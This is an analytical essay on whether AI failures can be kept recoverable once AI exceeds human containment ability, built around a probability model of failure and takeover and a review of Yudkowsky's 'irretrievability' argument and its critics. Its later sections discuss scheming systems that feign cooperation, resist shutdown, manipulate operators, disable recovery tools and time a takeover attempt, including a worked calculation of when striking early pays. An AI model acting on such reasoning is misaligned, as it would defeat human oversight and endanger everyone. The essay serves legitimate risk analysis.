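# Whether AI failures can be kept survivable once AI exceeds human ability to contain it

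## Recoverable failures and absorbing states

Severity bounding is a strategy for limiting how much harm a failure of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can do, so that someone can still stop the damage, repair it and change course. Its supporters assume that AI systems will sometimes fail badly despite efforts to prevent it. Prevention, by contrast, aims to make failures rarer. The two approaches can be combined, as in most warehouses, which have fire doors to limit the spread of a fire and smoking bans to make fires less likely.

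The main objection to relying on severity bounding is that some AI failures may leave nobody able to repair the damage. An AI system with its own aims, and abilities beyond what people can restrain, might exploit a failure by taking power and keeping it. If the objection is right, the strategy works for weak systems but fails above some level of capability. Judging the objection requires a few definitions and a little probability theory.

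Risk analysts usually measure a risk by multiplying the probability of a bad event by its severity. A 1% yearly chance of losing $10 million therefore equals a 10% yearly chance of losing $1 million, since both average $100,000 a year, and halving either factor halves the risk. The newsletter post *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* uses road traffic to argue for work on severity. Road deaths began to fall around 1970, even though the number of vehicles kept growing and cars were not getting slower. The post attributes this partly to seat belts, airbags and crumple zones, which make crashes less harmful but don't reduce their number, and partly to changed attitudes to drink-driving, which help prevent crashes. For AI, it proposes a similar division in which developers put safeguards on their models and the rest of society prepares for those safeguards to fail, for instance with better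 spam filters against automated phishing and compensation for its victims.

Road traffic is an easy case, though, because no crash, however bad, has ended the possibility of building safer cars. Multiplying probability by severity is a good guide when losses add up and next year's income can cover this year's loss, but not when one possible outcome would leave no later years, because it is then unclear what number to use for the severity. For an outcome like that, it is more useful to ask how likely it is to ever happen over a long period.

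### Losing control and getting it back

A misaligned AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. These aims need not be malicious. In one experiment, researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Misalignment at that scale is a nuisance, and people keep control of the system.

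Researchers disagree about what "loss of control" covers. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which refers to "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That wording leaves open whether humans could regain the ability. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the science by a large international group of experts, defined loss of control as systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the revised definition from the report's 2026 edition, under which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

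This small change in wording matters. "No clear path" describes what people know at the time, and they may still regain control even if they can't yet see how. "Extremely costly or impossible" describes the situation itself, but it combines two cases that severity bounding has to separate. Gruetzemacher separates them at the first level of his classification. People need a plan for regaining control when doing so would be extremely costly, but when it would be impossible, only work done beforehand can help. He hopes that hardening infrastructure can move some scenarios from "impossible" to "extremely costly".

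*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, also lists the possibility of regaining control among the points on which published definitions differ. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), the Playbook's own scheme has three bands. Deviation covers harm too small to have national consequences, Bounded Loss of Control covers severe damage that is difficult but possible to contain, and Strict Loss of Control is maximally severe and permanent. *Signals in the Noise* also contrasts its own view that loss of control is a matter of degree with an older literature that treated it as a threshold a system either crosses or does not. The two views are compatible, because loss of control can vary in severity and still have a point beyond which recovery is impossible.

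A *recoverable failure* is one after which people can still stop the harm, repair the damage and change course. They may keep some of these abilities and lose others. For example, a city that gets its electricity back from a system nobody dares to switch off has repaired the damage but lost the power to change course. Gruetzemacher separates containing a rogue system from neutralising it, and warns that people who lift the containment before neutralising the system face the same threat again, since copies may lie dormant on other machines. He would judge a recovery by its speed and by whether it keeps humanity's later options open.

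*Containment capacity* is the capability level of the most capable hostile AI system that people could still detect, stop and remove, using all their tools and institutions and any AI systems they can trust. It can rise as these improve and fall if institutions decay. Failures of a misaligned system well below this level are recoverable if people respond competently, but recovery from failures of a system above it depends on luck or on the system making little effort.

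### Why some people plan for failure

Severity bounding appeals most to people who expect the danger to last. If the chance of a serious AI failure is f per year, the chance of T years without one is (1 − f)^T. With f at 0.2, or one serious failure every five years on average, the chance of fifty years without one is about 1 in 70,000. If prevention cuts f tenfold, to 0.02, that chance rises to 36%, but the chance of two hundred years without a serious failure is still below 2%. Imperfect prevention delays failure, so anyone who thinks AI will be around for as long as electricity also has to consider what happens after a failure.

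Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the American policy research organisation RAND, gives a recent and full statement of this outlook. He starts from *Normal Accidents*, in which the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents will happen, however good the safety devices are, in systems whose many parts interact in unforeseen ways and are coupled so tightly that there is little slack for catching errors. Companies are now putting AI agents, programs that act quickly and on their own, into systems of this kind. Jackson therefore advises planners to assume "a future of inevitable normal AI accidents". He points to agents that have already wiped companies' code and leaked sensitive information, and to a 2026 Deloitte survey in which only one in five firms using AI said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. This is good evidence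 that small accidents are common and that many firms are unready for them, but it includes no figure for how often serious accidents will happen.

Jackson compares AI risk to fire. Small fires start all the time, and the danger is that they spread. He therefore recommends firebreaks: limits on how many actions an agent can take in an hour, narrow permissions, data centres that can shut off one customer's misbehaving system without shutting off everybody's, and ways to run banks, firms and power grids without AI if necessary. He also thinks these precautions give a country an advantage over its rivals. If AI brings a country 100 units of benefit a year and 102 units of accident costs, the country loses 2 units a year. A rival with the same benefits whose precautions cut accident costs by 5% has costs of 96.9, gains 3.1 a year, and overtakes the leader even if it adopted AI later. These numbers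 are only illustrative, but Jackson uses the same 5% cost advantage in his own notional comparison.

The argument holds as long as humanity can recover from each failure. None of his four future scenarios, including the one he calls a firestorm, ends in human extinction. The incidents he builds on cost from millions to billions of dollars or more, which he places well below a national or global catastrophe. In his worst scenario, he thinks the survival of firms and even nations may be at stake, but humanity as a whole always survives to do better. That scope is fair for a paper about competition between nations. But it means the paper supports limiting the severity of failures where that is possible, and offers little to answer somebody who doubts that it always is.

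Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) reach much the same advice by a more philosophical route in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They argue that writers on loss of control seldom define control, and they define it as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" and reliably achieve them. They say this requires four things: the ability to choose and revise goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to deal with obstacles; and subordinate parts whose goals fit those of the whole. Control in this sense belongs to somebody in particular and exists at many levels at once. If a delivery company's driver skids off the road, the company loses control of one lorry but can still deliver the parcels by sending another.

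People constantly lose control in this way and usually regain it once they fix the underlying fault. Some of the paper's examples involve AI. In December 2025 a coding agent at Amazon's cloud computing business deleted and rewrote a working environment, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. The payments company Klarna replaced much of its customer service staff with an AI system, found that service got worse in unusual cases, and committed to hiring people again. Both failures were recoverable because the firms kept control of more important things. From cases like Klarna's, Chin and colleagues conclude that organisations should hand work over in small, reversible steps and keep a way of doing it without the AI.

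They also say that a loss at a low level can become permanent and spread upward, as happened on the *Titanic*. With four flooded compartments, the ship would have stayed afloat and probably reached New York, but the iceberg opened five. Even then, the passengers would probably have reached New York if there had been enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation. The ship had severity bounding at two levels, its bulkheads and its lifeboats, but too little at either. More protection can be added at both levels, but this is less reassuring for AI because a capable misaligned system, unlike an iceberg, might look for a failure that exceeds the protection.

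### A model with three states

A simple model makes the disagreement more precise. In any year the world is in one of three states: *normal*; *incident*, when a serious AI failure is under way; or *takeover*, when AI systems hold decisive power and people cannot regain it. Each year, a normal world moves to incident with probability f, the failure rate. An incident leads to takeover with probability q, the escalation probability; otherwise people recover within the year and the world returns to normal. Takeover is an *absorbing state*, meaning that the world can never leave it after entering.

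The chance of a takeover in any one year is fq, so the chance of avoiding one that year is 1 − fq. If f and q stay constant and the years are independent, the chance of surviving T years is (1 − fq)^T, and the mean time until takeover is 1/(fq) years. Three cases over fifty years illustrate this.

| f (serious failures per year) | q (chance that a failure ends in takeover) | fq | Survival over 50 years | Mean time to takeover |
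|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.0002 | about 99% | 5,000 years |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | about 0.5% | 10 years |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 | about 61% | 100 years |

The table shows what follows from assumed values of f and q, not from estimates. Nobody has measured q, and it is hard to see how anybody could measure it directly. With f at 0.2 and q at 0.001, the world goes through about ten serious AI failures in half a century and almost certainly survives. If q is 0.5 instead, each failure has an even chance of being unrecoverable, and the chance of surviving the half-century is close to zero. Cutting the failure rate tenfold would then raise that chance to 61%.

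A tenfold improvement in severity bounding would have raised survival by the same amount. If f stays at 0.2 and q falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the product is again 0.01 and survival is again 61%. The formula contains f and q only as a product, so it gives no reason to prefer preventing failures to surviving them, and the better choice is whichever tenfold reduction is easier to achieve.

This means the objection to severity bounding has to be that beyond some level of AI capability, q stays high no matter how much is spent on lowering it. Pointing out that a takeover would be terrible is not enough, because the model already treats it as final. Nor is showing that q is high today, since if people could lower it, that would be a reason to spend money on doing so. If q can't be lowered, safety depends entirely on preventing failures. With q at 1, a 99% chance of surviving fifty years requires f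 to be no more than about 0.0002, or one serious failure in 5,000 years. With q at 0.001, the world could have a thousand times as many failures and be equally safe.

Suppose that in each month of an incident, people end it with probability r, it becomes a takeover with probability e, and otherwise it continues. The probability that the incident eventually becomes a takeover is then q = e/(e + r). If e is 1% and people have an even chance each month of ending the incident, q is about 2%. If e stays at 1% and r falls to 1% as well, q is 50%. Incidents this slow outlast the year that the simpler model allows them, but the formula for q still holds. Severity bounding can therefore work by making escalation harder or recovery faster. If r is zero and e is above zero, q is 1, because an incident that nobody can end eventually becomes a takeover. A misaligned system above containment capacity matters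 in the model because it can push r towards zero.

The weakest assumption here is that f and q are constant and independent. People who believe that failures are survivable may take more risks, which raises f. A long period without failures may leave them out of practice, which raises q. Jackson makes the corresponding case for small accidents, which he treats as part of learning to use a new technology. There is also little reason to expect q to stay the same for fifty years while AI systems become more capable.

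When q is uncertain, the chance of survival should be calculated for each possible value and then averaged. Someone who gives equal odds to q being 0.001 and q being 0.5, with f at 0.2, should put the chance of surviving fifty years at about 50%. Putting the average q into the formula gives 8%, which is wrong because it treats q as if it were drawn afresh each year, when the same value applies throughout. Severity bounding works well if q is 0.001 and hardly at all if q is 0.5. Most of the disagreement over the strategy is about which of these situations we are in, or at what level of capability the first turns into the second.

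### When the danger never ends

Over an unlimited future, any constant value of fq above zero is fatal. At 1% a year, the chance of lasting a thousand years is about 1 in 23,000, and it keeps falling towards zero after that. This is related to the gambler's ruin problem, which the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky uses to argue against the strategy.

Survival is still possible if the yearly risk falls fast enough. If p(t) is the value of fq in year t, the chance of surviving forever is the product of all the terms 1 − p(t). As long as no p(t) equals 1, that product is above zero exactly when the sum of all the p(t) is finite. If the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every decade, the yearly risks add up to about 0.15, and the chance of never having a takeover is about 86%. If the risk in year t is instead 1% divided by t, it still falls towards zero, but so slowly that the sum grows without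 limit and a takeover is eventually certain.

That certainty has limited practical importance because the condition on the sum concerns an infinite future. Under the second schedule, the chance of surviving a million years is still about 87%. For anyone making plans for this century, the size of the yearly risk over the next few decades matters far more. The condition does rule out a steady state in which the world tolerates a small, fixed risk of takeover forever. Either the risk must keep falling or the exposure must end. A society that relied only on bounding severity would have to keep lowering q while AI systems grew more capable, so its capacity to contain them would have to grow faster than their capabilities every year. Progress in building reliably aligned AI systems would lower f, which could reduce the sum even if q never changed.

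### What counts as absorbing

This argument assumes that people could never recover from a takeover. Extinction is clearly permanent, whatever the AI system's goals and however it would govern. In Chin and colleagues' terms, it is the form of complete loss of the ability to set goals in which whoever set the goals no longer exists.

Permanent disempowerment is less straightforward. Gruetzemacher notes that people could lose control for good without going extinct. These scenarios range from dystopias to the complete marginalisation of humanity, and in his view they would last indefinitely. That is a forecast, and someone living under such a regime could not check it. Chin and colleagues mention a patient in a coma and a deadlocked government, which cannot set goals but still exist and may recover. Many human tyrannies seemed permanent to their subjects and then fell, partly because tyrants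 age, quarrel with their heirs and need the labour of the people they rule. Whether an AI system would share any of those weaknesses depends on the system, so a definition of disempowerment cannot settle it.

The conclusion does not require takeover to be strictly permanent. Suppose people escape from takeover with probability x per year. In the long run, the world spends a share fq/(fq + x) of its time under takeover. If fq is 0.01 and the chance of escape is 1 in 10 each year, a takeover lasts ten years on average and the world spends about 9% of its time under one. If the chance of escape is 1 in 10,000 each year, the share rises to 99%. Takeover is then still not an absorbing state in the mathematical sense, but people living under it are very unlikely to see it end.

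The ten-year case is a long but escapable loss of control. It belongs with the "extremely costly" scenarios of the 2026 International AI Safety Report and, provided that people can contain the damage, in Apollo's Bounded band. It is an incident, not a takeover, so severity bounding applies to it. It is still very dangerous, because it could get worse with every month it continues and ending it may itself do great damage. Gruetzemacher points out that shutting down power infrastructure to stop a rogue system could disrupt the life support of billions of people. Whether a failure is recoverable also depends on who is affected. The *Titanic*'s owners went on running ships, but the failure was absorbing for the passengers who drowned. Likewise, an AI failure may be recoverable for humanity as a whole but absorbing for millions of people.

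The hardest case is gradual dependence, which happens without any AI seizing power. People hand over one task after another because AI systems do the work better or more cheaply, until they can no longer manage without the systems or can no longer agree to switch them off. Gruetzemacher classes this as accidental loss of control and puts it among the scenarios where regaining control is extremely costly rather than impossible. For accidental cases he recommends circuit breakers, which are pre-arranged interventions that trigger automatically and that people can quickly reset. These suit a runaway interaction between trading programs well, but they suit gradual dependence poorly because, by his own description, people in that case have lost the skills they would need while the systems are off. If people depend on the systems too much to switch them off, some of these scenarios belong among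 those where regaining control is impossible.

Some small-scale evidence supports the mechanism behind dependence of that depth. Chin and colleagues cite randomised trials in which people practised fraction problems with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. They solved 57% of the test problems, against 73% for people who had never had the assistant, so even a little help can harm unaided performance. But people who have got worse at fractions can learn them again, so the trials are not evidence of irreversibility. For a whole society, irreversibility would have to come from changes that are slow or impossible to undo, such as operators scrapping manual controls, trades losing their last teachers, or the population growing larger than the old methods could feed. This is why Jackson advises keeping fallbacks for infrastructure even where they cost money and seem redundant.

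The model cannot represent this path well, because f counts events and dependence grows gradually, perhaps without any day on which anyone would declare an incident. Permanent dependence is not always a takeover. Modern cities cannot live without electricity, but nobody thinks the grid has taken them over, since it has no aims. If the AI systems people depend on keep doing what people ask, and change when asked, people still hold power even if the dependence is permanent. If the systems are misaligned, the same dependence gives them decisive power without an attack, and the resulting state is as absorbing as one that follows an attack. Well before that point, dependence makes ordinary failures worse. For example, people who can no longer run a power grid by hand take longer to recover from the next incident, which lowers r and raises q.

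## The argument that a misaligned system beyond containment makes failure permanent

A misaligned system too capable for people to contain might prevent them from ever ending an incident, which would then continue until it became a takeover. The argument for expecting this has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The system's aims conflict with human correction, so it has a reason to resist retraining and shutdown.
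2. Its abilities and access exceed containment capacity.
3. It moves against people when it expects to win, and behaves acceptably until then.
4. The means of recovery are among the things it can disable.
5. Therefore, a failure of such a system ends in takeover.

Here, words like "aims" and "expects" describe behaviour and don't imply feelings. A chess engine defends its pieces and lays traps as if it wanted to win, and its opponent should plan accordingly. The example comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) reviewed the book for Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. His objections bear on several of the premises.

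Premise 2 could be false because containment works at every level of capability, or because rival AI systems keep one another in check. In either case, the argument would apply to no system. Premise 4 is not redundant, even though nobody can recover from a system that nobody can stop. Containment capacity depends on tools, and a system may be able to break some of them. For example, people might be able to remove a hostile system as long as their monitoring, backups and shutdown switches all worked. If the system could quietly disable the monitoring, it might be beyond containment even though its own abilities hadn't changed. A realistic estimate of containment capacity includes only the tools that would still work after the system attacked them.

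### From one critical try to irretrievability

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. In 2022 he summarized the argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, will kill everyone. Point 3 is that developers have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", the first time they operate an AI system at a dangerous level of intelligence, because a misaligned system at that level would kill everyone and leave no one to try again. He gives the example of a system that can get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the machines it hacks.

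He grants that people can first gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, but argues that they can't learn from the worst errors because nobody would survive them. He thinks that if people could go back four years after every catastrophe, they would find out within a century which ideas work, so in his view most of the danger comes from the lack of retries. His standard for success is also low. He would accept a powerful AI system that carried out some world-changing engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

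The other premises appear elsewhere in the same list. For premise 1, he observes that "you can't bring the coffee if you're dead", so a system with almost any task has a reason to avoid being switched off. For premise 3, he expects a misaligned system to persuade its programmers that it is friendly, and to keep up that appearance until it is nearly certain to win once it strikes openly. Premise 4 draws on his points that human operators can be manipulated and that a sufficiently capable system could soon do without human infrastructure.

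Yudkowsky (2026) argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that some projects end for good if they fail badly enough, and that building artificial superintelligence (ASI, AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task) is one of them. He suggests calling this the Irretrievability Problem because "one shot" has proved so easy to misread. Many readers took point 3 to mean that experiments on weaker systems are worthless, but he replies that he never said so. How much people can learn from weaker systems is a separate dispute.

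One of his examples is Viking 1, a probe that NASA landed on Mars in 1976. Its designers had expected it to need fixes after launch, so they built it to accept new software by radio. By 1982 its battery was wearing out, and that November engineers sent an update to stop it from running down too far. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. With its antenna facing the wrong way, the lander could not receive an update to undo the mistake. The engineers tried to work out where the antenna might be pointing so they could reach the lander, but they never made contact again.

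Yudkowsky concludes that the radio link did not make the lander as accessible as a car in a garage, because the link made up for the distance only while it worked. A reader objected that more care on Earth could have caught the bug before anyone sent it. That is probably true of this accident, but it doesn't help with the next one, and Viking's engineers were already careful. The accident is a problem for severity bounding because the repair destroyed the means of repair without any enemy being involved. A company is in a similar position if it lets an AI system administer the servers needed to shut that system down, and the AI system may also have a reason to disable those servers.

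Another of his examples is the Maginot Line, a chain of forts that France began to build in 1929 and designed around the lessons of the First World War. The line left a gap at the Ardennes forest. French commanders calculated that a German army would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the forest, which would give them time to bring up troops. Some war games suggested that Germany might do it faster, but the commanders disregarded them. In May 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes, and France fell.

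Yudkowsky then imagines a French official in 1929 who denies that the country has only one chance to get its defences right. The official says that French and German soldiers will clash many times, and that France won't collapse when the first Frenchman falls. He also expects to learn as the invasion proceeds, because the battalions will cross the border one at a time. Each statement is true, but none supports his conclusion, because France could survive losing many battles but not losing the war. He commits the fallacy of composition by reasoning from the parts to the whole. Similarly, a shoe company can discard a bad design and try another, but its founders usually get only one chance before the money runs out.

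The same reasoning applies to AI incidents. A hundred small failures that people contained and repaired are evidence that people can handle failures of that kind. They don't make the project of building ever more capable systems repeatable, because one sufficiently bad failure would end it. A slow failure may still leave too little time to respond, just as France could not build a new line of forts between the arrival of the first German battalion and the second.

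Readers disputed the history, though the argument about composition holds whichever side is right. One reader, relying on military historians, wrote that the Maginot Line was meant to push a German attack into Belgium, where the French army could meet it, and that it did so before the army lost the battle. The reply was that the route through the Ardennes had come up in war games and was enough to lose the war.

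A bigger difficulty for the analogy is that France recovered. Allied armies liberated it in 1944, drawing on men and factories that Germany had never managed to reach. In the three-state model, the fall of France was a terrible incident that lasted four years, not an absorbing state. A takeover of the whole world would leave no allies overseas, so the comparison understates how bad the AI case could be. It also shows that recovery comes from resources outside the winner's reach, and under premise 4, people would have none.

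The idea of irretrievability can easily be applied too broadly. In the comments on the essay, one reader asked whether every extinction threat is a one-shot problem, since extinction is always irreversible, and offered an approaching asteroid as a test. Another answered that a try is critical when the act of trying is likely to prevent further attempts. An asteroid mostly sets a deadline, and if a mission to deflect it fails with time left, the failure doesn't prevent a second mission. A failed attempt to build a safe superintelligence is different because the result may prevent anyone from trying again.

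"One try" is also a simplification. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, expects several critical tries, because each generation of AI will help to build the next and any of them could turn out misaligned. If there were only one, he would put the chance of success at about two in three, after allowing for people's usual optimism about their own projects. With two such tries, if they were independent, the chance of succeeding at both would be about 44%. His own estimate of the chance of failure is much higher, at 80% or 90%, mainly because he thinks companies racing one another won't stop to fix the problems they find.

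### A strong conclusion and a weak one

The premises can lead to a strong conclusion or a weak one, and people often argue about one while defending the other. The strong conclusion is that every failure of a misaligned system that people can't contain is a takeover. The weak conclusion is that people can't say in advance how bad a failure of such a system could get, or be sure that they would recover from it.

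MIRI's list comes close to the strong conclusion when it describes misaligned operation at a dangerous level as fatal to everyone. In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky still writes that a mistake with real superintelligence kills everybody, but he grants that some mistakes would be minor. He defends only the weak conclusion when he answers people who point this out by saying that a French general could equally have imagined a mistake with the Maginot Line that didn't lose the war.

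Taken literally, the strong conclusion is false even if all four premises are true. A system waiting for a chance to take power can still delete a file by mistake. People will restore the file, and the system has no reason to stop them. The strong conclusion could be true only if it were limited to attempts to take power, and even then the premises would have to hold without exception.

| Premise | What the strong conclusion needs | What the weak conclusion needs |
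|---|---|---|
| Aims conflict with correction | True of every such system | A real chance that it is true of some |
| Exceeds containment capacity | True whenever a system moves | True in at least some cases |
| Moves when it expects to win | Always, and the expectation is always right | Some chance of moving at a moment when it can win |
| Can disable the means of recovery | All of them that matter | Enough of them, in some cases |

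The difference shows up in the escalation probability, q. Let s be the share of serious failures in which the system is *scheming*, which means that it hides its real aims while it works towards power. Let w be the chance that a scheming system wins once it moves, and u the chance that a failure without scheming ends in takeover anyway. Then

q = sw + (1 − s)u.

The strong conclusion sets w at 1 for systems above containment capacity, so q is at least s. If every failure involves scheming, q is also 1. On the weak conclusion, sw is above zero, and nobody can be confident that preparing to respond well will reduce it to zero.

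This is enough to rule out some uses of severity bounding. For example, a regulator might allow a company to deploy a system because the largest possible loss is $10 billion and the company is insured for that much. That reasoning fails if the system is above containment capacity, because the possible loss then has no maximum. But the weak conclusion doesn't make severity bounding useless, because it is compatible with q being 0.9 or 0.0001. Getting from an unbounded worst case to a high probability of takeover requires arguing for the stricter versions of the premises.

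### Misaligned systems that don't seek power

The most direct objection to premise 1 is in a short comment under the 2026 essay. The commenter agrees that people get only one try if failed alignment produces systems that scheme to seize power. But failed alignment might instead produce *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well in training without doing the intended task, or a system that flails when it meets something new. On this view, these failures are not existential, and a crux is how likely a system is to scheme if its alignment has failed. The commenter doesn't estimate this probability.

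The objection is that a misaligned system may not resist correction. A coding agent that rewrites the tests so that its broken program passes them has cheated, but it may do nothing when an engineer restores the original tests. The agent that ran to the coin's old location was also misaligned, but it had no goal concerning retraining. If most misaligned systems are like this even when they become very capable, premise 1 is usually false, and people can switch such systems off and repair them despite their abilities.

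Yudkowsky argues that reward hacking is how a system pursues high reward when it is too weak to do anything worse. Such a system can fool the people who assign the reward, but with enough power it could also kill them and keep control of the reward forever. This argument works if the system pursues reward consistently, across situations and over long periods. It is less convincing if the system only learned a few tricks in training, because a habit of editing tests doesn't have to develop into a long-term plan.

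More generally, he thinks that resistance to shutdown follows from competent planning towards almost any goal, so training a capable planner to accept correction is like training a good calculator to answer 555 when someone asks for 222 + 222. The planner may learn to accept correction in the cases it has seen but resist it elsewhere. MIRI also tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but would not try to cause the shutdown itself. That failure is evidence that the property is hard to specify for an idealised agent, but it is weaker evidence about systems that companies train on data, which may not plan so single-mindedly.

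Kraus doubts premise 1 for a different reason. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training to evolution, which favoured survival and reproduction and produced people who crave ice cream. Kraus points out that AI companies can pause training to check on progress, add clever test cases and change course, whereas no engineer could do this with evolution. The companies also have to sell useful products and obey the law. The criticism is fair, and these differences make some kinds of misalignment less likely. But commercial testing favours systems that appear cooperative, and a scheming system would appear cooperative too.

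The comment about scheming goes too far in one respect, because a failure without scheming may still not be survivable. A system with wide powers could cause a catastrophe by mistake, and dependence on AI can grow slowly without any scheming. So u is above zero, though severity bounding is far more likely to lower it, because a system that fails by mistake doesn't work against the people trying to repair the damage.

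The chance of survival depends heavily on s, the share of serious failures that involve scheming. Suppose that a scheming system takes over nine times in ten, that other failures never end in takeover, and that there is one serious failure every five years. The chance of surviving fifty years is then about 91% if 1% of failures involve scheming (q = 0.009), but below 1% if half of them do (q = 0.45). These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured s for systems this capable.

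A low share is only reassuring if it comes from a low number of scheming failures. If serious failures happen once every five years and 10% involve scheming, the yearly danger of takeover is the same as if they happen twice a year and 1% involve scheming. An observer might well feel safer in the second case because the typical failure is much less harmful. Premise 3 also makes the share harder to estimate. A patient scheming system causes no suspicious incidents until it strikes, so people would see a record of only cheating and blunders whether there were no scheming systems or some that were waiting.

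### Acting too early and getting it wrong

The reason to believe premise 3 is that a system's behaviour when it can't win is little evidence of how it will behave when it can. Yudkowsky's analogy is that lending a man ten dollars doesn't test whether he would run off with a billion, because he can tell which sum is worth stealing. In the 2022 list, he adds that a system that could clearly defeat its creators would see little to gain from waiting another month.

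Waiting is risky, though, for a system that expects its developers to replace it. Suppose a system cares only about taking over, and would have a 10% chance of success today and a 90% chance next year. If d is the chance that developers replace or retrain it before then, waiting gives it a 0.9 × (1 − d) chance of success, so it does better by acting now if d is above 8/9, or about 89%. If its chances were 30% today and 60% next year, it would do better by acting now if d were above 50%. Yudkowsky's point about waiting another month is about a system that already expects to win, so it doesn't cover this case.

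A system in this position might well act early and lose. People would then have a recoverable failure and clear evidence that the system was misaligned. But a system has less reason to act early if it expects its successor to share its aims, or if it helps train its successor and can pass its aims on, because it then loses little when developers replace it. A system that can get some of what it wants by cooperating also has less reason to take the risk, which is one argument for offering AI systems something in return for good behaviour.

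Early failures don't refute the argument as it applies to systems that people can't contain. A misaligned system that acts early and loses is usually still containable, which is largely why it loses. Early action would change how many misaligned systems pass the limit of containment unnoticed. If acting early is common, people will catch many of them before that point, but if it is rare, the systems that pass it will be those that waited.

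Another objection is that a takeover would be a first try for the AI system too. No data exist on how a whole society responds to such an attempt, so a system planning one has to generalise from situations unlike the real one. Yudkowsky says developers face a similar problem, since they can learn only from experiments that don't kill everyone if they fail. A reader commenting on the essay asked whether the first attempt would therefore probably fail. Someone replied that the gap in intelligence removes the problem, because an adult playing a single game of chess against a baby won't lose. A further reply was that a computer can check chess moves in advance, whereas human society is full of feedback that nobody understands well. This last point seems right for a system only slightly beyond our ability to contain it, which could easily misjudge its chances, but it becomes less convincing as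 the gap widens.

Others pointed out that a war is a single try for both sides, and somebody usually wins it. The attacker only has to make fewer mistakes than the defender. A single contest also gives the weaker side a better chance than a series does. A player who wins 70% of games wins about 84% of best-of-five matches, so the weaker player's chance drops from 30% to about 16%. If the system is stronger than everyone trying to contain it, people should prefer that it get only one attempt.

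A misaligned system may get more than one attempt at taking over. A failed attempt that nobody detects does the system little harm, and people may detect others only after it has copied itself somewhere safe. One participant guessed that an AI system would have between ten and a thousand tries. If each had an independent 1% chance of success, ten would give it about a 10% chance overall, and a thousand would make success all but certain. The attempts wouldn't be independent, because people would tighten security after each one they noticed. But they would have to stop every attempt, since a single success would be enough for the system. Even a failed takeover could kill everyone, for example if the system released a disease but then couldn't keep itself running.

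Premise 3 therefore holds as a tendency. Systems that plan well have a reason to wait until they can win, but some will misjudge when to act or run out of time. The strong conclusion depends on neither ever happening, while the weak conclusion holds as long as some systems avoid both.

### Recovery tools that a system can't reach

Premise 4 would fail if people kept some means of recovery beyond the system's reach. They might keep copies of essential software on disconnected machines, manual controls for power stations, or ways to cut a data centre's power without using a computer. The Allied armies were such a means for France. Viking 1 had none, because its software could be repaired only through that same software.

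Keeping a switch off the network isn't enough, however, because someone still has to notice an attack, decide to respond and carry out the decision. A system that can't reach a switch in a locked room may still persuade the person with the key that nothing is wrong. This illustrates MIRI's point that human operators are not secure systems. Yudkowsky compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone in the thirteenth century, who could inspect every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold. He thinks people understand their own minds about that poorly, so they might see a system's entire strategy against them and not recognise how it works.

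Cutting the power to data centres would also have to happen early, because it only stops a system that still needs them. On his account, a sufficiently capable system would seek independence from human infrastructure early on, and once it had that independence, cutting the power would no longer stop it.

In his review, Kraus argues that intelligence and power are different things. In the main story of the book he reviews, an AI system called Sable steals a copy of itself, gets into biological laboratories, starts a pandemic and eventually takes over the world. Kraus identifies several points where Sable could be stopped. Better security at AI companies would make the theft harder, and better security at the laboratories would make the pandemic harder to start. Fast, cheap language models could monitor the system's memory and messages for signs of malice. He also doubts that even a superhuman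 system could invent decisive weapons quickly, especially if it were only moderately superhuman, because technologies such as self-replicating microscopic factories could be hard for it to invent too.

Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the details of the story don't matter. They compare a conflict with a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 meeting a modern army. The cavalry could not have listed the weapons that were about to defeat it, and blocking one of them would not have helped. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a flaw in the story refutes the argument, but it assumes a gap as large as two centuries of military technology. A few well-placed obstacles might stop a system that is only a little ahead of its opponents, and the comparison doesn't show how far ahead a system has to be before such obstacles stop mattering.

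The strict version of premise 4 is that such a system could disable every means of recovery that matters. Nobody has shown this, and it is least plausible for systems only slightly beyond human ability to contain them. The looser version is that people can't know in advance that any particular means of recovery would survive an attack by an opponent better at planning than they are. This is much harder to reject. Kraus takes roughly this position on the whole argument. He thinks Yudkowsky was premature in telling a newspaper columnist that AI had a 99.5% chance of killing them, but he also thinks it is far too early for sceptics to declare victory, since even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

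Kokotajlo is much more pessimistic than Kraus, but he too thinks that people can make failure survivable on some critical tries. Layers of redundancy and monitoring might help, as might a system of paying AI systems for cooperation. Someone replying under the essay agreed that research into what goes on inside AI models could also do this by catching a failure before it is too late. Another participant asked what the company would do after surviving a failure. If it goes back to building more capable systems because its competitors are catching up, it will face the same problem again with a stronger system.

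## Whether there is one capability level at which recovery ends

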